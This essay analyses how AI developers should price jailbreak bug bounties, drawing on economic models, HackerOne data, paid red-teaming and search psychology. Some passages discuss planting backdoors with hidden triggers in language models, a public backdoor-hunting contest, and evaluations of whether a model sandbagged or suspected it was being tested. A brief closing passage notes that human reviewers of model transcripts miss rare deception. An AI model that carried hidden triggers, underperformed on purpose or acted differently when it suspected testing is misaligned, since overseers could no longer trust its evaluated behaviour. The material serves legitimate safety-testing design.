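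The attackers' effort stays steady because of the simple formula for P. Gal-Or and colleagues report that a higher bounty has the same effect on the race when P is instead a researcher's share of everyone's total effort. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends the model to include the cost of triage, and uses a ratio of this kind so that attackers can respond to how hard researchers search.

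The bounty that maximises the developer's profit is:

p = ½ [L + (c/d)W − r] − c(n + m)(n + m − 1) / (2mK)

Each extra dollar of potential loss raises the best bounty by 50 cents, and each dollar's worth of reputation lowers it by 50 cents. The bounty should also rise if attackers stand to gain more, or if a severe flaw is more likely to remain. AI tools that made searching easier for attackers than for researchers would raise it too. If the attackers' advantage is large enough, though, the bounty needed to outpace them isn't worth paying.

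Relative prices matter as well as the overall level. In the model, experts ignore minor flaws if severe ones pay better for the effort. When testing its classifiers, Anthropic similarly raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

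### How large a single prize should be

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) leaves out attackers and examines more closely who decides to search. Several people can look for one flaw, and each knows what searching would cost them. Anyone who searches finds the flaw with probability q. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, wins the prize V.

People search only if their cost is below a threshold:

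threshold = V × chance that anyone finds the flaw / expected number of searchers

A larger prize raises a searcher's expected pay, which brings in people whose time is more expensive, such as specialists with well-paid jobs. But each new searcher reduces the others' chance of winning, which limits how many join.

Let H be the value to the payer of having the flaw found. The best prize maximises (H − V) multiplied by the chance of discovery. If H is low, no prize is worth offering. If H is very high, the payer should raise the prize until everyone searches and then stop, since more money can't bring in anyone else. In between, the best prize rises with H. For a very large crowd in which the cheapest search costs s, Gersbach and colleagues derive a formula:

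V = H × s × ln(Hq/s) / (Hq − s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding the flaw is worth $1 million, the cheapest search costs $1,000 and each searcher has a 10% chance of success. The best prize is about $46,500, and someone finds the flaw 99% of the time. If each searcher's chance is only 1%, the best prize rises to about $256,000 and the chance of discovery falls to 90%. A payer with access to many cheap searchers can offer far less than the flaw is worth, but a flaw that is harder to find needs a much larger prize.

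Inviting more people is not always a substitute for paying more. In one of the paper's examples, where most people have high search costs, going from two potential searchers to four lowers the chance of discovery from 31.1% to 29.2%, because the prospect of extra rivals deters more searching than the newcomers add. Gersbach and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this problem disappears if the flaw is hard enough to find, as a universal jailbreak presumably is. Gal-Or and colleagues find a stricter limit for private programmes. In their race model, a developer facing ten attackers should invite only about five experts, since a larger group would weaken each expert's incentive to work.

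Gersbach and colleagues prove that, with a fixed budget, a single prize gives the highest chance that someone finds the flaw. Moving some of the money to a second prize, for another person who finds the same flaw, gives people less reason to start looking. Anyone who finds the flaw has a chance at the first prize, but the second is available only if somebody else finds it too.

A single prize can still be a bad deal for the payer. In one example, there are two potential searchers, discovery is worth 2 and the prize budget is 1. A single prize leads to discovery 89% of the time, and the payer gains 0.89 on average. Splitting the budget into prizes of 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the chance of discovery to 84%, but it also lowers the average payout from 0.89 to 0.72, so the payer's average gain rises to 0.96. The split helps only because the original prize was too large. A single prize of about 0.86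 would give the same result, and a payer who can choose the size of the prize never needs a second one. This result applies to several people finding the same flaw, so it isn't an argument against paying for each different jailbreak, as Anthropic does.

### When to stop raising the bounty

Under these models, a program should raise its bounty until the harm avoided by the extra findings equals the extra payments. Those payments include the increase on every flaw that researchers would have reported at the old bounty.

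Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer receives ten valid reports a year and pays $10,000 for each. Without a report, each flaw has a 6% chance of leading to an attack that costs $1 million, so each report prevents $60,000 of expected harm.

| Bounty | Reports a year | Total payments | Extra payments | Extra harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | $100,000 | | |
| $20,000 | 14 | $280,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 |
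| $30,000 | 16 | $480,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 |

Each report avoids $60,000 of harm, so doubling the bounty from $10,000 to $20,000 is worthwhile, but raising it again to $30,000 is not. The first increase costs $180,000, including $100,000 for the ten reports that the developer would have received anyway. It brings in four new reports, so each one costs $45,000, more than twice the posted bounty. The second increase brings in only two more, at $100,000 each, even though the $30,000 bounty is half the value of the harm avoided.

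The rule can also use the supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in valid findings divided by the percentage change in reward. If H is now the harm avoided per finding and e is the elasticity, the best bounty is:

p = H × e / (1 + e)

If reports rise in proportion to the bounty (an elasticity of 1), the developer should pay half the harm avoided. Gal-Or and colleagues reach the same answer for minor flaws, where their model has this elasticity. The best bounty is a fifth of the harm at an elasticity of 0.25 and three-quarters at an elasticity of 3. Wang and colleagues measured a high elasticity for the most valuable bugs at Google, which would justify paying a large share of the harm for those bugs.

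Paying more for existing reports adds expense. OpenAI's top-ups on recent awards in November 2026 could not have prompted those reports, because the flaws had already been reported, though the payments may have earned some goodwill. Developers can limit such costs by raising rewards only where they expect few reports. OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for people who test newly launched features, according to Pogorelec. Its safety bounty excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes.

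The case for a high bounty is strongest when a developer receives almost no reports. If nobody would claim $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, doubling the offer adds nothing to the rewards paid until someone claims it. OpenAI doubled its biology reward to $50,000 with the stated aim of finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone exploits them, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. If one report lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in ten thousand, it would be worth $100,000. But most of that damage would fall on the public. Gal-Or and colleagues model a developer that maximises its own profit. Such a developer would count only its own losses, including fines and lost customers, so the bounty it finds most profitable could be much too low for everyone else.

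### Whether attackers look for the same jailbreaks

Reporting a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used that flaw or something else the same repair blocks. Gal-Or and colleagues model a race between researchers and attackers in which somebody always finds a severe flaw if one exists, so attackers find every one that researchers miss. Oyama and colleagues question this assumption. They cite research by RAND, a think tank, which found that the rate at which two parties independently discovered the same software flaw was under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. RAND attributed the low rates partly to the two sides looking for different flaws with different techniques. Oyama and colleagues also cite work that found systematic differences between the flaws attackers exploit and those bounty hunters report.

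I know of no comparable rate for jailbreaks.

These figures all come from ordinary software, and there are reasons to expect the overlap to differ for AI models. An attacker who wants help with one step of one weapon needs only a jailbreak that works on that question. OpenAI's biology bounty reserves its full reward for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic's shift in rewards also pushed testers towards broader ones. Researchers who pursue these rewards may pass over narrow jailbreaks that would be enough for an attacker. But researchers don't need to find the same prompt an attacker would use. If a developer uses one report to train a filter that catches a whole family of attacks, the filter may block prompts that no researcher tried.

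In the model, an attack ends the race because it alerts the developer, who then repairs the flaw. But someone who uses a jailbreak to get forbidden instructions may alert nobody, so the jailbreak could keep working. A researcher who finds it later can still prevent harm, so a bounty could be worth paying even if an attacker found the jailbreak first.

### Whether a report closes the jailbreak

Schechter's measure depends on the developer repairing every reported flaw. Otherwise the cost to break falls to the cost of learning a known trick. AI developers can't yet fully meet this condition. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If a model's weights (the files needed to run it) have been published, the developer can't force users to install a repair.

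Developers can still make jailbreaking take longer. Davies describes models where the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, and credits engineering investment for such gains. A report that helps a developer add hours to an attacker's work has some value even if other jailbreaks remain.

The sizing rule can allow for this by multiplying the harm avoided by the share of attacks that the repair stops. In the invented example, a repair that stopped half of the attacks would cut the value of a report from $60,000 to $30,000. Doubling the bounty would still cost $180,000 a year but would avoid only $120,000 of harm, so the developer should leave it at $10,000. If the developer improved its repairs until they stopped every attack, the ten reports it already receives would avoid another $300,000 of harm a year.

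## The case that effort falls as flaws run out

Most models that favour higher bounties describe the search for a single flaw. A programme that runs for years needs researchers to keep finding flaws, and each repair leaves one fewer to find. People who doubt that price alone can keep researchers searching argue that the easy flaws are found first, and that no affordable bounty compensates for the harder search that follows.

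### The launch peak and the decline after it

The main evidence comes from Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, who studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked when a programme launched and then fell, roughly according to this formula:

rate in week t = rate in week 1 × t^−0.4

The rate falls to about 40% of its week 1 level by week 10 and about 16% by week 100. For a programme, 20 valid reports in the first week would imply about eight in week 10 and three in week 100.

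Economists call this front-loading, but the curve falls more gradually than the term suggests and never reaches zero. The same programme would collect about 114 reports in its first ten weeks and 507 in its first 100, so more than three-quarters of those would arrive after week 10. Its first year would bring about 65% of the reports from its first two years.

Finding some early flaws takes researchers almost no effort, because automated scanners pick them up. Later ones can take hours of mapping a company's network and working out who has access to what. Two of the 35 programmes did not follow the pattern. Twitter received reports at a nearly constant rate, and VKontakte, a Russian social network, had its busiest period months after launch. Publicity or a change in a programme's terms could produce such exceptions.

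In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a larger set of HackerOne data, with more than 3,800 monthly observations from 2014 to 2020, and found that programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged. They compared each programme with itself over time, allowing for changes in its bounties, and estimated that monthly reports fell by 0.128 for each month of age. The median programme received four reports a month, and by that estimate a programme at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer a month than one at the 25th.

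This estimate is fragile. When Sridhar and Ng did not adjust for lasting differences between programmes, the effect of age was much smaller and statistically insignificant. Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, did not confirm that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. But neither version could measure scope. If older programmes had added new systems for researchers to test, the extra findings would have hidden part of the decline.

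### Why rising rewards may not keep up

Maillart and colleagues explain the decline with a model of one researcher in one programme. After each find, the chance of a further one shrinks by a factor β, and the reward changes by a factor Λ. If P is the chance of finding the k-th flaw and R is the reward for it, the expected payoff U is their product:

U(k) = P(k) × R(k)

U(k+1) = β × Λ × U(k)

Rising rewards make up for the falling chance of finding a flaw only if β × Λ is at least 1. If the chance halves after every find, the reward has to at least double. In the invented example below, the first flaw pays $1,000, β is 0.5 and the reward grows by half after each find (Λ = 1.5).

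| Flaw | Chance of finding it | Reward | Expected payoff | Reward needed for a payoff of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 2nd | 25% | $1,500 | $375 | $2,000 |
| 3rd | 12.5% | $2,250 | $281 | $4,000 |
| 4th | 6.25% | $3,375 | $211 | $8,000 |
| 5th | 3.1% | $5,063 | $158 | $16,000 |

The reward for the fifth flaw is five times the reward for the first, but the expected payoff from looking for it is less than a third as large. Keeping the expected payoff at $500 would require a reward of $512,000 for the tenth flaw.

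Even that might not be enough. Maillart and colleagues compare the researcher's position to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a game's prize doubles each round while the chance of winning it halves. Each round adds the same amount to a player's expected winnings, yet few people would pay much to play, because most of those winnings come from prizes they will almost certainly never receive. A researcher might reasonably prefer a 50% chance of $1,000 to a 0.1% chance of $512,000.

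In the HackerOne data, the reward for the k-th flaw grew roughly as k^1.40 and the chance of finding it fell as k^−1.85, so the expected payoff fell as k^−0.45. By the tenth flaw, the reward had grown 25-fold, but the chance had fallen to 1.4% of its starting value and the expected payoff to about 35%. These curves imply that the payoff drops by 27% between the first flaw and the second, but by only 4% between the tenth and the eleventh. Because the table holds β constant, it overstates how quickly a persistent researcher's prospects worsen.

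A developer also has no easy way to pay one person more for a fifth flaw than for a first, because bounty tables set rewards by severity. OpenAI's loyalty bonus is closer to the rising rewards the model implies, but its multiplier of 1.15 offsets only a 13% fall in the chance of success.

For jailbreaks, β depends partly on how the developer defines "novel". If Anthropic treats two related techniques as one, a researcher who has sold it the first must search much more widely for another. A more generous definition would keep β higher, but Anthropic would then pay for near-copies.

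### Why researchers move on

A researcher can avoid the decline in expected payoff by moving to another programme. When Maillart and colleagues followed researchers across all the programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly with each find, in proportion to k^0.19 for the k-th flaw. By the tenth flaw it was about 55% above its starting value, whereas it had fallen by about 65% for someone who stayed in one programme. By the table's figures, searching for a fifth flaw in an old programme is worth $158, compared with $500 for a first flaw in a similar new one.

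Each researcher contributes only a limited number of flaws to a programme. The cut-off is about 40 in the paper's text but 400 in a caption. People search with the techniques they know, so a specialist in login systems may soon run out of things to try, while someone with different skills will notice different flaws.

That would explain why large crowds find many flaws. The number of flaws found grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many findings. But a company with many products probably attracts more researchers and also has more flaws, which could produce the same pattern. The exponent therefore doesn't prove that doubling the number of researchers in one programme would double its findings.

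A developer therefore gains from a large crowd, while each member faces more competition and more duplicate reports. The bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they looked for less crowded targets. Eleven used a programme's age as a sign of how thoroughly others had searched it, and twelve preferred newer programmes. Six preferred older ones, for reasons including the programmes' experience in handling reports and the amount of public information about them. In the larger survey, age ranked near the bottom of the reasons for choosing a programme.

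There is less evidence that new programmes take reports away from old ones. Sridhar and Ng read a regression on new launches by Maillart and colleagues as showing such an effect, but they object that the cause could run the other way, with companies signing up because existing programmes are doing well. To avoid this problem, Sridhar and Ng used news of data breaches, which pushes companies to start programmes whatever is happening on HackerOne, and found no statistically significant effect.

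Their estimate is too imprecise to show whether new programmes reduce reports to existing ones. In the version that compares each programme with itself, each new launch in a month reduced an existing programme's reports by about 0.15, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.46 to a gain of 0.17. Ten launches could eliminate all the median programme's reports or add nearly two. The thesis had found a reduction.

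Switching programmes has drawbacks too. Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of researchers transferred between Google's own programmes, probably because the programmes cover different software. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that a programme with modest payouts can earn a hunter more overall, because "you submit more bugs because you know it better". Researchers may be most willing to move between programmes that reward the same skills. Jailbreakers, for example, can try a familiar technique on a new company's model in minutes.

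### Fewer flaws or fewer hours

The number of findings equals the hours of searching multiplied by the findings per hour, but a bounty programme usually records only the findings. If a programme goes from 20 reports a month to eight, researchers may have cut their time from 1,000 hours to 400 while finding flaws as easily as before, or they may still spend 1,000 hours and find far fewer flaws. In the first case, the system is no safer and the developer needs to win researchers back. In the second, the system has probably improved.

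Repairs and falling effort can also reinforce each other. If repairs cut findings per hour by 40% and researchers respond by cutting their hours by 40%, findings fall by 64%. A developer that used the number of reports to measure the remaining flaws would overestimate its progress. Neither Maillart's data nor Sridhar and Ng's include hours, so we can't tell from the t^−0.4 curve how much of the decline comes from each cause.

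After Google raised its bounties in July 2024, the number of high-value bugs increased at first but seemed to taper off in later 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these bugs may have become harder to find because researchers had reported so many in late 2024. This is what we would expect if effort falls as flaws run out, but by then rival companies had also raised their rewards and AI tools had changed how people search. The total number of bugs kept growing.

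### New people and new versions

One remedy is to rotate researchers, for example by inviting a new group to a private programme every few months. Rotation works if researchers run out of ideas while flaws remain. A veteran who has tried every technique they know may have a 3% chance of another find, while a newcomer with different tools might start close to 50%. If no flaws remain, the newcomer will do no better than the veteran.

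Rotating researchers also discards knowledge. As Ozment noted, researchers have to learn a product only once. A developer that replaces them pays for that learning again. It would make more sense to add newcomers while keeping the veterans who still find flaws.

Another remedy is to relaunch the programme around a new version. New code brings new flaws, and an announcement may recreate some of the excitement of the original launch. Three of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that old programmes become worth another look when new code comes out. OpenAI's bonus for flaws in recent features rewards hunters for searching new code, and its biology bounty has moved from one model to the next.

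Google's experience in 2025 offers some support. It added AI products to its bounty for abuse risks, which had not been part of the 2024 reward increase. Reports of exceptional quality rose, and most of the additional ones concerned the new AI products. Better search tools may have helped, but this pattern suggests that new targets mattered. New targets may have a weaker effect for jailbreaks, because a new version of a language model may share many of its predecessor's weaknesses, and a researcher who retries old techniques on it is not exploring anything new.

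HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model of the market for unknown software flaws, also concludes that price alone doesn't control that market. It finds that bounties are especially useful for less mature software, and that paying for better search tools is a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stockpiles of flaws. Better tools help people find more flaws per hour, which a higher bounty cannot do directly.

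### Planting a flaw to restart the search

Researchers may ignore an old programme because they doubt there is anything left to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting a flaw and offering a prize for finding it. Someone looking for the planted flaw may find a real one.

In their model, each researcher compares the cost of searching with the expected reward, much as in the earlier calculation of expected pay. With one real flaw and one planted flaw, a researcher searches if the cost is below:

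threshold = chance the real flaw exists × chance of winning its prize × real prize + chance of winning the planted prize × planted prize

Doubt about whether a real flaw exists reduces only the first part of the sum, because the planted flaw certainly exists. The developer also chooses how hard the planted flaw is to find.

The paper gives an example with two researchers. Each researcher's cost of searching, converted to dollars, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The developer values finding the flaw at $20,000 and has $5,000 for prizes.

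If the developer offers the whole $5,000 for the real flaw, researchers search only if searching costs them less than $1,212, and the developer gains $882 on average. A planted flaw can raise the threshold to $2,222 and the average gain to $1,111. The developer can do this within the budget by offering about $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one so easy that anyone who searches will find it. The planted prize costs the developer about $630 on average, and the developer learns nothing about its product when someone claims it.

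A developer with more money could get the same result without planting flaws, by offering a prize of about $9,400 for the real one. This would attract the same researchers at the same average cost, because the developer would pay the prize less often. In this model, the only advantage of planting flaws is that the developer needs less money on hand. Real researchers might prefer a smaller prize that they are much more likely to win, but the model assumes that they care only about average pay.

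Planting a flaw has a stronger advantage if researchers underestimate the chance that a real one exists. In the model, everyone agrees on this chance. Suppose instead that the researchers in the example put it at 10% when it is really 50%. If the whole budget goes on the real flaw, their threshold drops to $248. Raising it back to $2,222 with that bounty alone would take about $47,000, more than twice what the flaw is worth. The developer can do the same within the original $5,000 by offering about $2,640 for the real flaw and $2,360 for the planted one, which raises the developer's average gain from $185 to $890.

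But if the researchers are right about the 10%, the developer loses about $570 on average from the same offer. A planted flaw can draw people to a system with nothing left to find, so the developer needs independent reason to think that flaws remain.

In the model, one planted flaw is enough because its only purpose is to persuade people to start searching. A dollar of prize money is most persuasive when attached to the flaw they are most likely to find, so spreading the money over several flaws of varying difficulty gains nothing. But the model treats searching as a single decision, after which a researcher has a fixed chance of finding each flaw. In practice, someone could find an easy planted flaw in ten minutes and stop. A developer that wanted a thorough search might do better with a harder planted flaw where it suspects real ones, or with several in different parts of the system.

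Researchers also need to believe that the planted flaw exists, especially if nobody finds it. The developer could make a cryptographic commitment by publishing a coded fingerprint of the altered software before the programme opens. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, and once the developer discloses the software afterwards, anyone can check that the two match. The developer could instead give participants encrypted evidence, with a trusted third party holding the keys, or ask a notary to confirm that the flaw was planted. A zero-knowledge proof would show in advance that a flaw exists without revealing where it is, but such proofs are still difficult to produce for practical software.

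Gersbach and colleagues also suggest that developers could use planted flaws to judge how thoroughly people have searched, or could first read reports from people who have also found the planted flaw, since they have shown some skill. They hope that planting flaws will renew interest in old programmes. They cite Sridhar and Ng for the claim that new programmes draw researchers away from old ones, but Sridhar and Ng's published results do not support it. Gersbach and colleagues did not test any of their proposals on real researchers.

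### What a planted flaw could be in an AI model

The closest equivalent in a language model is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a specific trigger. A developer could train a model to answer a chosen phrase with a harmless but unmistakable sentence, and pay the first person to find the phrase. This need not take much training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) cites evidence that the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger.

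In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest that gave the public access to three large models with backdoors and a smaller one for practice. About 15 people found the practice backdoor and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two, according to the official results reported by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Many more people presumably tried. People who search for flaws for a living have little incentive to look for ones this hard to find.

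The contest's organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to train the three backdoors, according to zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would cost $50,000, not counting prize money. A developer could spend less by planting a simpler backdoor in a smaller model, but researchers would then be searching a different system from the one the public uses.

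Backdoors can also fire unintentionally. The trigger for the practice model was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street found that just mentioning pi often set off the backdoor. In a public product, ordinary users would have triggered it by accident. It could also be hard to remove. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. It would be safer to plant a backdoor only in a separate copy of the model and delete that copy when the programme ends. Anthropic already gives its bounty researchers a separate copy.

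A more basic problem is that looking for a backdoor may not lead anyone to a jailbreak. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, anyone who searches has a chance of finding both the planted flaw and the real ones. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant describes making progress by examining the models' internal workings after prompting had failed. People who test Claude or ChatGPT from outside can't examine those models' internal workings. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, another contestant, Kruger (2026), describes spending considerable early effort trying to extract passwords and other secret tokens that the models did not contain. A prize for a planted backdoor could pull researchers away from the flaws that the developer most wants to find.

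Proving that the flaw exists is easier. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a contest with seven models, only one of which had an undeclared trigger. The organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before launch, and contestants can check a solution themselves because the right sentence sets off the hidden behaviour. Every published scanner the organisers could run on the models missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious, which would have led anyone relying on them to search the wrong model.

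A developer might avoid many of these problems by planting the flaw in the filters around the model. It could add a harmless stand-in topic, such as the recipe for a fictional chemical, to the list that the filters block, and leave a gap in that protection. Researchers would look for the gap with the same techniques they use against the real safeguards, and the winner would learn nothing dangerous. The developer could close the gap without retraining the model. It would still have to keep the gap from extending to real weapons, which may be hard if one filter covers both.

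## The case for paying for time instead of findings

Planting a flaw assures researchers that there is something to find. Researchers on a red-team contract don't need that assurance, because the developer pays them to search even if they find nothing.

When the chance of finding a flaw in a 40-hour week falls from 10% to 2%, as in the earlier example, a bounty hunter loses four-fifths of their expected pay. A researcher on a $100-an-hour contract earns $4,000 either way, while the developer's cost per flaw rises from $40,000 to $200,000. A contract doesn't make rare flaws cheaper to find, but a developer that hires 50 testers can afford 49 weeks without a finding far more easily than one person can.

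Testers paid for their time can also follow leads that take a long time to pursue. When experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They also built custom software that made the attack stronger, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A bounty hunter would have had no guarantee of payment for that extra work.

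Bounties pay nothing for a careful report that a tester looked for a problem and didn't find it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo also found signs in the model's reasoning that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. That finding couldn't be submitted as a bug, but it would matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the result.

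### Forms of paid testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's own work. For example, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could do with the published weights. Few outside groups could repeat such large experiments, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and recommending changes. The third kind relies on subject experts. OpenAI gave biologists and others a version of its model that refuses nothing and asked them to score how much it would help someone less experienced.

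OpenAI treats red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards, as a separate activity. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries red-teamed GPT-4o before its release, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Over several months of access, they saw the model at different stages of training, which testers cannot do through a public bounty on a finished product.

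Developers also return to the same specialist organisations and government institutes. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and gave its o3 model as an example. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so a developer can get weeks of expert work from them without hiring anyone.

OpenAI offers every third-party assessor compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, and some decline it. But it doesn't publish hourly rates or typical fees, so a researcher can't compare a contract with a bounty as easily as one bounty with another. It does say that some testers get models without safeguards and that some can read a model's reasoning. Such access carries risks. OpenAI has disclosed that a configuration error let models reach the internet during exercises that were meant to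 be cut off from it, run by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI.

A research grant pays in advance for a project that the researcher proposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, runs a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund, with company and philanthropic money. A grant suits an open-ended question, such as whether a new kind of safeguard has a general weakness, because the researcher can change direction without renegotiating. Once the funder has paid, it has little control apart from refusing the next application.

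Competitions with a fixed prize pool are closer to bounties. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run contests with the UK AI Security Institute in which members of the public attack AI agents for a share of the money. The organiser knows the total cost in advance, however many flaws the entrants find. If prizes go to the highest-ranked entrants, somebody wins even when the agents prove hard to break, so entrants don't have to worry that there is nothing to find. But their average winnings fall as more people enter. A $100,000 pool works out at $2,500 each for 40 entrants, but only $500 each for 200. The contest also ends on a set date, so the developer has to arrange another one if it wants the testing to continue.

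### What the payer cannot see

The main weakness of paying for time is that the developer can't easily tell whether a reviewer worked hard, because if flaws are rare, diligent and idle reviewers alike will usually find nothing. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot observe.

Suppose that a tester who works hard for a week has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. A tester who coasts, by running a few familiar prompts and writing them up, has a 2.5% chance. Coasting leaves time for other things, which the tester values at $1,500. The tester could earn $4,000 elsewhere for a hard week, so any contract has to offer at least that on average. A bonus per finding makes hard work worthwhile only if the extra chance of earning it outweighs the free time:

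(0.10 − 0.025) × bonus > $1,500

The bonus therefore has to exceed $20,000. Three contracts that all pay $4,000 on average for a hard week give quite different results.

| Contract | Weekly fee | Bonus per flaw | Average value of a hard week | Average value of coasting | Pay if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $5,500 | $4,000 |
| Pure bounty | $0 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 | $0 |
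| Fee plus bonus | $1,600 | $24,000 | $4,000 | $3,700 | $1,600 |

With a flat fee, a tester who cares only about money will make little effort, and each flaw found will cost the developer $160,000 instead of $40,000. A pure bounty gives the tester the strongest reason to work hard but pays nothing in nine weeks out of ten. A fee plus a bonus still makes hard work the better choice and provides some income every week.

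The mixed contract may also cost less. Most people want extra pay for accepting an uncertain income, and economists often assume that this extra rises with the square of the bonus. On that assumption, a tester who would want another $1,000 a week to accept the pure bounty would want only about $360 for the mixed contract.

The mixed contract works less well as flaws run out. If the chance of finding one falls to 2% in a week of hard work and 0.5% in an idle week, the bonus has to exceed $100,000 to have the same effect, and a diligent tester would earn it about once every 50 weeks. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with online workers in which higher bonuses improved results only if people believed that more effort would make a difference. A tester who has found nothing for six months may no longer believe that effort matters.

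It would be better to pay the bonus for finding a planted flaw. If a diligent tester finds it 80% of the time and an idle one 20% of the time, any bonus above $2,500 is enough to make diligence worthwhile. The planted flaw has to look like the real ones, or the tester will learn to hunt for it and ignore everything else.

AI developers can also see more of the work than most employers of security testers, because every prompt runs on their servers. They could check how many approaches a tester tried and how long each one took. But a tester can pad the prompt log with minor variations, and the log doesn't record time spent thinking. Some outside organisations need to keep their testing private from the developer, and OpenAI agrees not to keep their data when the testing requires it.

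OpenAI's policy is that payment for a formal assessment never depends on the results. Among assessors, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out work paid that way. An assessor who earned more by reporting a danger would have a reason to exaggerate it, and readers outside the company couldn't check the claim. This is less of a problem in red teaming, because the developer can reproduce each jailbreak before paying for it. A flat fee therefore suits testers whose reports are meant to inform the public, while testers who help the developer find flaws to fix are better paid a fee plus a bonus.

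### Whether paid testers stay alert

A tester may want to work hard and still miss things, because attention drops when there is seldom anything to find. The best-known evidence is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many images without a tool, they gave up sooner, often in less time than it usually takes to find one.

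Some of these errors are mistaken key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar test with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of common tools and 31% of those that appeared in 2% of images. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many had seen the tool but answered "no" out of habit.

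Experts doing their own jobs have more time and more at stake, but they also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study, though one might expect them to try harder with patients they believed were real.

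The rarest items may be the easiest to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players inspected luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, and that this shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability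 to tell targets from other objects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, regularly interrupted 60 people to ask whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

These experiments probably apply best to testers who read large numbers of model outputs in search of rare misbehaviour. These testers are given the outputs, most of which are harmless, and decide whether each one shows misbehaviour. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts showed a model deceiving its user, a reader would overlook 30 of them at the radiologists' clinical miss rate and 12 at their laboratory rate. But a transcript takes longer to check than a picture of a suitcase, and a reader can go back to it, which should prevent some of the hasty errors that Fleck and Mitroff found.

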